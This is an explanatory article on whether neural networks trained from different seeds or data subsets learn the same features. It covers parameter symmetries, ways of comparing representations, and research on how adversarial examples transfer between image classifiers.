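# Whether deep networks learn the same features across training runs and data subsets

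## What counts as the same feature in two networks

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, most of which are called weights. In training, an algorithm starts from random values, runs the network on examples and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many thousands of times. Several parts of this procedure are random, so two people who train the same design on the same data will usually end with different weights, though often with nearly the same accuracy. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting points and got accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. These similar scores don't show whether the four networks had picked out the same things in the images. Researchers therefore study which parts of what a network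 learns survive a change in the random choices or in the data.

### Layers, units and representations

A network is a sequence of layers, each made of units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results (usually with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the unit's activation for that input. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, apply the same small set of weights at every position of the image, and the resulting map of activations is a channel. Li and colleagues count a channel as one unit.

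*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), defines a layer's representation as the table of its activations on a fixed set of inputs, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. A row shows how the layer encodes one input, and a column shows which inputs activate one unit.

A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network encodes, such as a vertical edge or the presence of a dog. Some researchers look for it in a single unit. Others look for a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of units, or a subspace, meaning everything that several directions can produce together. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, cite the days of the week, which language models can arrange in a circle, so that no single direction captures them.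 They argue that a claim about "the same representation" is incomplete until it specifies which changes to a representation count as only redescribing it. The more changes a researcher counts as redescription, the fewer properties remain on which two networks could agree or differ.

### What can differ between two training runs

A training run is one complete training of a network, from starting weights to final weights. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, list the places where chance enters it:

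- the starting weights;
- the order of the training examples, which the program shuffles;
- data augmentation, such as random crops and flips of the images;
- random operations inside the network, such as dropout, which switches off units at random during training;
- low-level arithmetic on the graphics processor, where the same numbers can come up for addition in a different order and rounding then gives a slightly different sum.

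Setting the seed, the number that starts a random number generator, makes everything on this list repeatable except the arithmetic. For the software library that Summers and Dinneen tested, the only remedy was to turn off the variation in the arithmetic, which reduced speed by about 15%.

Two networks can also differ because of their hyperparameters or training samples, neither of which varies by chance within a run. Hyperparameters are settings that a person picks, such as the number of layers or the size of each training step. The training sample is the set of examples the network trains on, and another draw from the same population would have given a different set.

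Summers and Dinneen varied one source of randomness at a time and held the rest constant. For each source, they trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Whichever source they varied, two trained networks disagreed on between 10.5% and 10.7% of the test images. Changing one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the computer can store produced roughly as much variability as any other source. It seems that training itself amplifies tiny differences and that their origin hardly matters. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports a similar result for hardware, with weights diverging within 100 training steps even when everything else was held constant. The sources are less interchangeable when training is short. For runs of a single pass through the data, *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test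 Sets* (2023) reports that any one source alone gave 25–40% less variance in accuracy than starting weights, data order and augmentation together.

The timing of a disturbance also matters, though the evidence is less clear. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network at a chosen point in training, perturbed one copy and trained both on with identical random choices. Changing a single weight at the very start sent the copies to separate low-error regions. The same small perturbations had much less effect only 0.5% of the way into training. But when Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data and only then introduced randomness, final accuracy varied nearly as much as before. The two results need not conflict. Kwok and colleagues perturbed the network once and measured how far apart the final networks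 lay, whereas Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue to the end and measured accuracy.

Many experiments change several of these things at once. A "different seed" often means both different starting weights and a different data order. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) varied only the starting weights of their first two models, which were small networks that break another network's activations into parts. Both models received the same data in the same order. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that mixing the sources of chance does little harm when studying a network's predictions, but they do not cover hyperparameters or the training sample. When two networks differ in both data and starting weights, an experimenter needs another pair, with the same data and different starting weights, to tell how much of the difference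 comes from the data.

### Different weights, same function

Two networks can differ in every weight and still compute exactly the same function. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units (units between input and output), one output and no biases:

a = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂)

b = ReLU(3x₁ − x₂)

y = 4a − b

Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, does not change the function a network computes. This property is called permutation symmetry. Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The first hidden unit has incoming weights 1 and 2 and outgoing weight 4, and the second has incoming weights 3 and −1 and outgoing weight −1. For the input (2, 1), the hidden activations are 4 and 5, and the output is 16 − 5 = 11. If the two units swap places and keep their weights, the activations become 5 and 4, but the output is still 11, and the outputs also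 match for every other input. Yet none of the six weights equals the one in the same position in the original network. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and because the starting weights are random, there is no reason to expect the seventh unit in one run to correspond to the seventh in another.

ReLU units allow a second kind of change. If we multiply the incoming weights of a by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the activation a for the input (2, 1) becomes 40, and it still contributes 0.4 × 40 = 16 to the output. This rescaling symmetry holds because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for every positive c. It fails for negative c because the unit would switch off when it used to be active. Other nonlinearities have their own symmetries. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such changes, including one for tanh that flips the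 signs of the incoming and outgoing weights instead of rescaling them.

If W₁ is the matrix of the hidden layer's incoming weights and W₂ the matrix of its outgoing weights, each of these changes to a ReLU layer replaces W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹, for some invertible matrix g. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which matrices g a given nonlinearity permits. For ReLU, they are permutations, positive rescalings and combinations of the two.

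An arbitrary rotation is not on the list because it mixes the units. In the example, the input (2, 1) gives the sums (4, 5) before the nonlinearity. A quarter turn changes these to (−5, 4), and ReLU then gives (0, 4). The 5 is lost, and no choice of outgoing weights restores the old output for all inputs.

If the rotation comes after ReLU, no information is lost. The activations (4, 5) become (−5, 4), and changing the outgoing weights from 4 and −1 to 1 and 4 still gives −5 + 16 = 11. A following linear layer can undo any invertible linear map of the post-ReLU activations in this way. But the rotation does change the individual units. A ReLU unit never outputs a negative number such as −5, so the rotated activations could not have come from a ReLU layer.

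Godfrey and colleagues tested this difference on a small convolutional network with about 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They transformed the weights of one layer ahead of its ReLU, either by a random permutation with rescaling or by a random rotation. Then they froze everything up to that layer and retrained the layers above. Accuracy fell significantly less after the permutation and rescaling than after the rotation. They cautiously suggest that this may justify the practice of studying single units in ReLU layers. That justification depends on the nonlinearity, however. In a purely linear network, any invertible g leaves the function unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues show that the same holds for one pair of weight matrices (the queries and keys) inside the attention layers of transformers, the design behind current language models.

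### Five levels of agreement

Since so many changes leave a network's function alone, it helps to keep apart several senses in which two networks can agree.

| Level | Two networks agree when | Changes that make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the weights in corresponding positions are equal | none, unless the comparison first corrects for unit order and scale |
| Single units | each unit has a counterpart whose activations rise and fall on the same inputs | reordering; rescaling, if the comparison uses correlation |
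| Subspaces | a group of units in one network can be rebuilt as weighted sums of a group in the other, and the reverse | any invertible linear mixing within the group |
| Arrangement of inputs | inputs that are similar to one another in one layer are similar in the other | reordering, rotation and usually a uniform change of scale |
| Behaviour | the same input gives the same output | anything inside the network that leaves the outputs alone |

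Two networks can represent the same subspace with different units. Suppose that two units of one network have activations (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) on three inputs, and that two units of another have (2, 1, 3) and (1, 2, 3). No unit has an exact counterpart. But (2, 1, 3) is twice (1, 0, 1) plus (0, 1, 1), and (1, 2, 3) is (1, 0, 1) plus twice (0, 1, 1). The first pair can likewise be recovered from the second, so both pairs span the same subspace. Li and colleagues found something similar in their image classifiers, which shared low-dimensional subspaces more reliably than the particular units that spanned them.

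Researchers can compare how two networks arrange the same inputs by computing the similarity of every pair of inputs within each network and then comparing the two tables of similarities. This does not require matching individual units across the networks. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used measure of this kind, gives the same score if a network's activations are rotated.

Two networks can agree at one level and differ at another, as the two-unit network shows. For a second input, (1, 3), its hidden activations are (7, 0) and its output is 28. The angle between the activations for the two inputs, (4, 5) and (7, 0), is about 51 degrees. After the tenfold rescaling of a, the activations are (40, 5) and (70, 0), which are nearly parallel, with an angle of about 7 degrees. The outputs are still 11 and 28, and each unit's activations still correlate perfectly with their values before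 the rescaling.

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained networks with two hidden ReLU units on XOR, the task of telling whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Training produced six distinct solutions in two families, which compute different functions and arrange the inputs in nearly uncorrelated ways. They then took a solution from one family, added a unit with an outgoing weight of zero, which cannot affect the output, duplicated that unit and rescaled the copies. This moved the arrangement of inputs towards that of the other family without changing the function. Such changes can make the arrangements nearly uncorrelated in networks that compute exactly the same function, or highly correlated in networks that compute different functions. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all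 solutions are created equal*, had proved a similar separation between function and arrangement for two-layer linear networks. In one demonstration, they chose weights that made the hidden activations of a set of items trace the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved its task perfectly.

These results show what is possible. Nobody expects ordinary training to produce the elephant, and experiments have to determine how much of this freedom training uses. But the results place a burden of proof on anyone who describes the geometry of a single trained network. Yao and colleagues argue that if a function-preserving change can alter a property, the property should be attributed to that network and its training procedure until someone shows that it holds across seeds and training runs.

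Klabunde and colleagues point out that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks with different representations can still behave the same way, and even matching outputs may only mean that the test inputs were easy.

In trained networks, similarity at one level sometimes tracks similarity at another, but not always. Kwok and colleagues compared the distance between two networks' final weights with the loss barrier, the rise in loss (the error that training minimises) along the straight line between those weights. The two were strongly related in small image classifiers but showed little or no relation in fine-tuned language models. They also reordered the units of one image classifier to match its perturbed twin, but this did not shrink the barrier. Their method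 may have missed a better ordering, though they think it more likely that the twins had come to compute different functions.

Whether two networks learn the same features depends on the level of comparison and on what differed between the runs. A study that changes only the starting weights and matches single units can find large differences, while a study that changes the training data and compares behaviour finds much in common, and both results can be correct. The evidence about behaviour includes the 2013 finding that one network's adversarial examples (inputs altered very slightly to cause an error) often fool another network with different hyperparameters or training data.

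## The 2013 experiments on shared adversarial examples

That finding comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. ICLR (2024), which published the paper, made it runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on attacking and defending neural networks. Most of the paper is about adversarial examples, but it opens with an experiment on what single units encode.

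### Single units and random directions

To find out what a unit detects, researchers had usually collected the images that activate it most and looked for what those images had in common. If φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations on an image x, and eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, then the activation of unit i is ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists.

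Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random list of numbers, v. If three units have activations (2, 0, 1) and v is (0.5, −1, 2), the score is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. A feature here is a direction in the layer, and training would not be expected to favour a random direction like v.

They tried this on a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, and on AlexNet, which classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. The images that scored highest in a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the images that most activated a single unit. For instance, one MNIST unit responded to digits with a straight diagonal stroke, and one random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaningful information lies mostly in the whole space of activations rather than in the individual units.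 If so, finding no counterpart for a unit in a second network reveals little, since the two networks may still share the subspace.

The evidence for this is thin. Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and gave no score. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, slides from a reading group, points out that people are very good at finding a theme in random collections, and raises the question of how much meaning they would see in images picked at random. A later measurement also counts against the claim about units. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) randomly rotated the activations of an AlexNet layer and found that single units then matched 80% fewer distinct visual concepts. Accuracy was 51.7% when they retrained the upper layers on rotated activations, compared with 51.9%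 without the rotation. The space holds the information the task needs, but units match recognisable concepts more often than random directions do.

### The smallest change that alters the label

Szegedy and colleagues defined the search for an adversarial example, the slightly altered input that a network misclassifies, as a minimisation. Take an image x of m pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1, and let f(x) be the label that the network assigns to it. For a chosen wrong label l, the task is to find the change r that solves

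minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here ‖r‖₂ is the length of r, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The last condition keeps every pixel within its permitted range.

Suppose a classifier of two-pixel images outputs "yes" when 3x₁ + 4x₂ is above 3 and "no" otherwise. The image (0.5, 0.5) scores 3.5, so it gets a "yes". An attacker who changes only the first pixel has to lower it by about 0.17 to get a "no". Changing both pixels in proportion to their weights, by −0.06 and −0.08, also lowers the score to 3, but the length of this change is only 0.1. In an image with hundreds of pixels, the attacker can spread the change across all of them, so that each pixel changes much less.

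Deep networks have no such simple formula, so Szegedy and colleagues solved an approximate problem instead:

minimise c|r| + loss_f(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss is small when the network confidently assigns the label l, and c sets the price of distortion. If c is too high, the image hardly changes and keeps its old label. If c is too low, the label changes but the image is more distorted than it needs to be. They therefore searched for the value of c that gives the least distortion while still producing the wrong label. (The paper calls this the minimum c. But c multiplies the distortion, so the smallest change goes with the largest c that works.)

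For each c they ran box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimisation algorithm that uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves and keeps each variable between fixed limits. This changes only the image, not the network's weights.

The method succeeded for every network and image tested. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, too small to see. The method also worked on a car detector built on a network of about a billion parameters trained on unlabeled YouTube images.

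### Testing one network's examples on another

These results show that each network is vulnerable, but the vulnerabilities could differ from one network to another. The evidence that networks share them is transfer. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) defines transfer as the case where "the same adversarial example fools more than one model".

Szegedy and colleagues tested for transfer among six models trained on MNIST. Three were linear classifiers with no hidden layer, which differed in the strength (λ) of their weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Two were networks of sigmoid units, which apply a smooth nonlinearity with outputs between 0 and 1. These networks are named by layer size, so 100-100-10 has two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs. The sixth was a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a layer of 400 units first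 trained to reconstruct the images.

The experiments measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / 784), where x is the original image, x′ is the altered image and 784 is the number of pixels. For each model, training images were altered until the model got all of them wrong. The linear classifiers needed an average distortion of 0.062 with the weakest weight decay, 0.1 with a stronger one and 0.14 with an extreme one. Stronger weight decay made the attack harder but did not prevent it, and it raised the error on the unaltered training images from 6.7% to 10% and then 21.2%.

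Szegedy and colleagues then tested each model's adversarial examples on the other five models. In the table, each row is the model the examples were made for, and each column is the model tested. The entries are error rates that count any wrong label, even if the two models gave different wrong labels.

| Images | Linear, λ = 10⁻⁴ | Linear, λ = 10⁻² | Linear, λ = 1 | 100-100-10 | 200-200-10 | Autoencoder | Distortion |
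|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% | 0 |
| Made for linear, λ = 10⁻⁴ | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.062 |
| Made for linear, λ = 10⁻² | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% | 0.1 |
| Made for linear, λ = 1 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% | 0.14 |
| Made for 100-100-10 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% | 0.058 |
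| Made for 200-200-10 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% | 0.065 |
| Made for autoencoder | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% | 0.086 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.0% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 15.6% | 11.3% | 22.7% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% | 0.3 |

The two sigmoid networks give the clearest comparison because they made no errors on the unaltered images. Examples made for the 100-100-10 network caused errors 6.6% of the time in the 200-200-10 network, and examples made for the 200-200-10 network caused errors 20.3% of the time in the 100-100-10 network. Random noise of 0.1, which is larger than the distortion in either set of examples, caused no errors. Noise of 0.3 caused error rates of only 5% and 4.3% in the two networks.

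Random noise does little harm because it is spread over 784 dimensions, one per pixel. Noise of 0.1 per pixel has a total length of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, but it typically moves the image by only 0.1 along any one chosen direction. An adversarial distortion of 0.058 has a total length of only about 1.6, but it lies along directions to which the first network is sensitive. If a second network were sensitive to unrelated directions, examples made for the first should harm it about as little as noise does. They harm it more, so the two networks must be sensitive to some of the same directions.

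The linear columns are harder to interpret because the classifier with λ = 1 already got 21.2% of the unaltered images wrong. Its 21.1% error on the examples made for 100-100-10 is therefore not evidence of transfer. The same examples did transfer to the classifier with λ = 10⁻⁴, raising its error from 6.7% to 28.9%.

The examples also differed in the size of their distortions, which complicates the comparison. Among those made for linear classifiers, examples with distortions of 0.062, 0.1 and 0.14 fooled the 100-100-10 sigmoid network at rates of 2%, 35.9% and 48.1%. The heavily penalised classifiers may have had more in common with that network, or their examples may only have had larger distortions, and it is impossible to tell which from the table.

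### Training on separate halves of the data

All six models had learned from the same 60,000 images, so their common weaknesses might have come from accidents of that particular sample. Szegedy and colleagues asked whether the effect would "generalize even to models trained on completely different training sets". To find out, they split the training images into two disjoint halves of 30,000 and trained three sigmoid networks:

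- M₁, a 100-100-10 network, on the first half;
- M₁′, a 123-456-10 network, also on the first half;
- M₂, a 100-100-10 network, on the second half.

All three networks had a test error of 2% or 2.1%. This time the adversarial examples came from test images, which none of the networks had trained on.

| Images | M₁ | M₁′ | M₂ | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for M₁ | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 0.062 |
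| Made for M₁′ | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% | 0.059 |
| Made for M₂ | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% | 0.058 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 0.06 |
| Made for M₁, amplified | 100% | 98% | 43% | 0.1 |
| Made for M₁′, amplified | 96% | 100% | 22% | 0.1 |
| Made for M₂, amplified | 27% | 50% | 100% | 0.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 0.1 |

Before amplification, examples made for M₁ fooled the different architecture trained on the same half of the data 26.2% of the time. They fooled the same architecture trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for noise. Only the 26.2% figure suggests a large effect of the data. Examples made for M₁′ fooled M₁ just 6.25% of the time, even though both networks had trained on the same half. Examples made for M₂ fooled both of these networks more often, 8.2% of the time, despite M₂ having trained on the other half.

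The unamplified transfer rates may also come from a small sample. Each rate matches a whole number of images out of 256, after rounding, so Szegedy and colleagues may have tested 256 images rather than all 10,000 in the test set. If so, the 5.9% rate represents 15 errors, compared with the six or so that noise would have produced.

The amplified examples give a much clearer result because they can reveal a similarity between networks that the smallest distortions don't. An example with the least possible distortion lies right at the boundary where the first network changes its label, so a second network can have nearly the same boundary and still classify the image correctly. In the two-pixel case, suppose a second classifier outputs "yes" when 4x₁ + 3x₂ is above 3, and also gives the original image a score of 3.5. After the change of −0.06 and −0.08, its score is 3.02, and the label stays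 "yes". If the same change is made 60% larger, the score falls to 2.73 and the label flips. But for a classifier with the weights 4 and −3, the two pixel changes cancel exactly, so amplifying them has no effect.

At a distortion of 0.1, examples transferred between the two networks trained on the same half of the data 98% of the time in one direction and 96% in the other. Between networks trained on different halves, the rates were 43%, 22%, 27% and 50%, about eight to eighteen times the error rate caused by noise of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples remain hard for networks trained on disjoint data but lose much of their effect. Changing the architecture as well as the data made no consistent difference. Examples made for M₂ fooled M₁′ more often than they fooled M₁, even though M₁ had the same architecture as M₂.

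The distortions in the table are a better guide to the amplification than the paper's description of it. The printed formula, x + 0.1(x′ − x)/‖x′ − x‖₂, produces a change with a total length of 0.1, or about 0.004 per pixel, which would shrink the distortion instead of enlarging it. The paper also describes the increase from 0.06 to 0.1 as 40%, but it is about two thirds.

### The missing seed comparison

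Szegedy and colleagues say that adversarial examples can still fool networks trained from different initial weights, but none of their tables shows the effect of changing only the weights. M₁ and M₂ trained on different data, and M₁ and M₁′ had different architectures. A control would have required another 100-100-10 network trained on the first half of the data from a different seed. The drop to 43% on M₂ would be due to the data if the amplified examples for M₁ had fooled this network 95% of the time, but the starting weights alone could explain the drop if the rate had been 45%.

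M₁ and M₁′ have layers of different sizes, so they cannot have started from the same weights, yet amplified examples made for one still fooled the other almost every time. This indirect evidence makes the data the more likely cause of the drop. But Szegedy and colleagues trained only one network per condition, so their results don't show how much the rates would vary if all three were retrained.

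Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio later compared seeds directly in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). They trained two copies of an ImageNet classifier that differed only in their starting weights and the order of the examples. The transfer rate between the copies was 56–58% for an attack that takes a single step and 13–15% for one of their attacks that takes many small steps. Transfer can therefore be far from complete even with identical data, and the rate depends heavily on the attack. A rate across data subsets should be compared with the rate between two seeds under the same attack and at the same distortion, rather than with 100%.

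Variation between seeds may be small in some settings. *TREND* (2020) tested ten seeds of one architecture against one another on CIFAR-10 and found that an average of 8,166 adversarial images transferred, with a spread of only 104. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, mattered more than the seed.

The 2013 networks were also small, had no convolutional layers and classified simple images of digits. Szegedy and colleagues ran only early, qualitative tests on a convolutional network, AlexNet, which suggested similar behaviour. Other researchers have since found transfer much more widely. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured it for several kinds of classifier trained on different data subsets. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds strong transfer between separately trained networks, including networks trained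 to resist attacks.

### Vulnerability without an account of transfer

Szegedy and colleagues had a partial explanation for why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. For each layer of AlexNet, they calculated an upper bound on the factor by which the layer can magnify a change in its input. The bound for the second convolutional layer was 10. The bounds multiply from layer to layer, so a tiny change to the image could in principle cause a large change in the output. This calculation could rule out adversarial examples if the bounds were small, but it can't prove that they exist. According to the reading-group slides, such a bound covers the worst case over all possible inputs, which may be far from any real image.

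The bounds also leave transfer unexplained, as *Intriguing properties of neural networks* acknowledges. Two networks could both amplify small changes, but in different directions. In their discussion, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to almost every image, much as rational numbers lie close to every real number. They left open how often such examples occur. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that transfer would then be especially surprising, since there would be no obvious reason for two networks to make errors at the same precise points. They proposed instead that adversarial examples fill broad regions.

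## Why adversarial examples carry over between networks

### The linear explanation

If adversarial examples fill broad regions, a change made for one network only has to point in roughly the right direction to fool another. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy derived such regions from the arithmetic of a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. Suppose an image has n pixels, the weights have average magnitude m, and an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The most harmful change moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by εmn. For a fixed ε, the total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels.

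Suppose a linear classifier has one weight for each of an image's 784 pixels, and every weight is 0.05 or −0.05. The image scores 2, and any positive score means "yes". Changing each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92, so the answer becomes "no". If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by only 0.14.

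Suppose a second classifier has weights of the same size and also gives the original image a score of 2. If its weights have the same signs as the first classifier's on 80% of the pixels, the altered image loses 0.6 × 3.92 = 2.35 points and is misclassified again. If the signs match on 60% of the pixels, the loss is only 0.78 and the label stays the same, but a change of 0.26 per pixel would flip it. If they match on half the pixels, the effects cancel no matter how large the change is.

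Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that deep networks behave almost linearly over short distances, because designers choose nearly linear units, like ReLU, to make training easier. They proposed that trained networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training set. That classifier would learn nearly the same weights from different subsets of the data, since a learning algorithm that generalises can't depend much on the particular sample. This would explain why two networks often give an adversarial example the same wrong label.

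To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep network trained on MNIST and showed them to two shallow models. One was a softmax classifier, which computes one linear score per digit. The other was a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds to how close an image is to a stored point and is much less linear. When the deep network and the softmax classifier both made an error, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the deep network and the RBF network.

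The difference favours the linear explanation, though both figures are far above the 11% expected from picking one of the nine wrong digits at random. Some of the agreement may come from a shared preference for certain digits. When Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a deep network pure noise, 45.3% of its confident answers were "5" and none were "8". They did not vary the training subset in this test, so the claim that different subsets give nearly the same linear classifier remained a conjecture. They acknowledged that linearity doesn't explain every shared error.

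### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

Tramèr and colleagues measured how broad the adversarial regions are by counting, for a given image, the directions, all perpendicular to each other, in which a change of fixed length causes an error. The loss rises fastest along the gradient, and a change at an angle to the gradient gives only a fraction α of that rise. The squares of these fractions add up to at most 1 across perpendicular directions, so no more than 1/α² directions can each give a fraction α. If a fifth of the full rise is enough to cause an error, there can be up to 25 such directions. If half is needed, there can be at most four.

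On MNIST, an average of 44.28 directions fooled one fully connected network, and 24.87 of these also fooled a deeper one. A random change within the space spanned by the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Fewer directions transferred between two convolutional networks, where 15.18 fooled the first and only 2.24 of these also fooled the second. The changes had a length of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel, roughly three times the size of the unamplified distortions of 2013. Smaller changes would give lower counts.

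Transfer rates also depend on how the attacker searches. Between the same two fully connected networks, changes that followed the gradient transferred about 95% of the time. Another method, which searched only the small region around an image where the first network is exactly linear, found changes that transferred 17% of the time.

Tramèr and colleagues then compared, for pairs of models, how far an image can move in a given direction before each model changes its label. For two neural networks, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first's. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close together in random directions and in the direction of an image from another class. The exception was attacks made for a support vector machine, a kind of linear classifier, which the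 researchers attribute to how they built it. Some transfer therefore needs no special shared weakness, because two classifiers with nearly the same boundaries tend to make the same errors just beyond them.

The boundaries may be similar partly because of the data. Tramèr and colleagues took images of 3s and 7s and shifted each one towards the average image of the other digit, a direction computed from the class averages without using any network. Accuracy fell least for a convolutional network, from 99.9% to 76%. It fell from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model.

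Two accurate models can both be vulnerable to adversarial examples without sharing them. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by altering images of the digits 3 and 7, giving two central pixels the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. The product of the two pixels then identifies the digit perfectly, but a weighted sum of them gives no information, because each pixel is positive as often as negative in both classes. A linear model could not use this signal, while a quadratic model, which can multiply pixels together, relied on it. Before the alteration, adversarial examples transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterward, each model was still easy to fool, but the changes that fooled one did not fool the other. Transfer therefore depends on whether the models rely on the same patterns.

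### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many of these shared patterns are real regularities in the data. They define a feature broadly, as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.3, and an attacker can lower it by 0.5 for every image. The average then falls to −0.2, so the feature helps predict the label in ordinary images but, on average, indicates the wrong label in attacked ones. Ilyas and colleagues call such a feature non-robust.

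Their main experiment tests whether a network can learn to classify ordinary images from non-robust features alone:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. It was a ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network with connections that skip layers.
2. They altered each training image very slightly so that this network assigned it a chosen wrong class.
3. They relabelled the altered image with that wrong class. A picture of a cat, for instance, now had the label "deer", though to a person it still showed a cat.
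4. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and wrong labels only.
5. They tested the new network on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

In one version, they chose each wrong class at random, and the new network classified 63.3% of the clean test images correctly. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer". Accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. On nine groups of animals from ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with the next class.

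In the version with the fixed shift, every training image labelled "deer" looked like a cat, so a network that learned the visible shapes would call a clean cat a deer. But the new network gave the shifted label to only 16.2% of the clean images and the correct label to many more. It must have learned mostly from the tiny changes, and what it learned also worked on unaltered images.

The random version is weaker evidence, because the changes could also have slipped faint traces of robust features into the images. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy from the randomly relabelled set but 6.81%, less than chance, from the set with shifted labels. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that matches the ImageNet result in Ilyas and colleagues' paper. The CIFAR-10 total is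 63.3%.)

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) attributes another objection to Eric Wallace. The altered images carry information about the first network, so the new network may merely have copied that network. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works across architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights. It could be copying features, but that is what they had claimed. If the copied features had been quirks of the first network with no connection to real images, the new network would have failed the clean test.

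To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the set with shifted labels. They also trained ordinary networks of the same architectures and measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled them. The architectures that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often. These are only five data points, and they compare architectures rather than seeds. But we would expect this pattern if transfer depends on two networks using the same non-robust features.

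In these experiments, a feature is a function of the image, so the results don't show where in a network it is encoded. Two networks could respond to the same faint pattern through quite different units.

### Examples that fool only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that non-robust features can't explain all adversarial examples. He trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and ten more from other random starting weights. He then looked for changes to images that would make the first network give a chosen wrong label while the other ten stayed correct. These changes were easy to find, and they fooled the first network about 99% of the time but almost never fooled a newly trained network that hadn't been used in the search.

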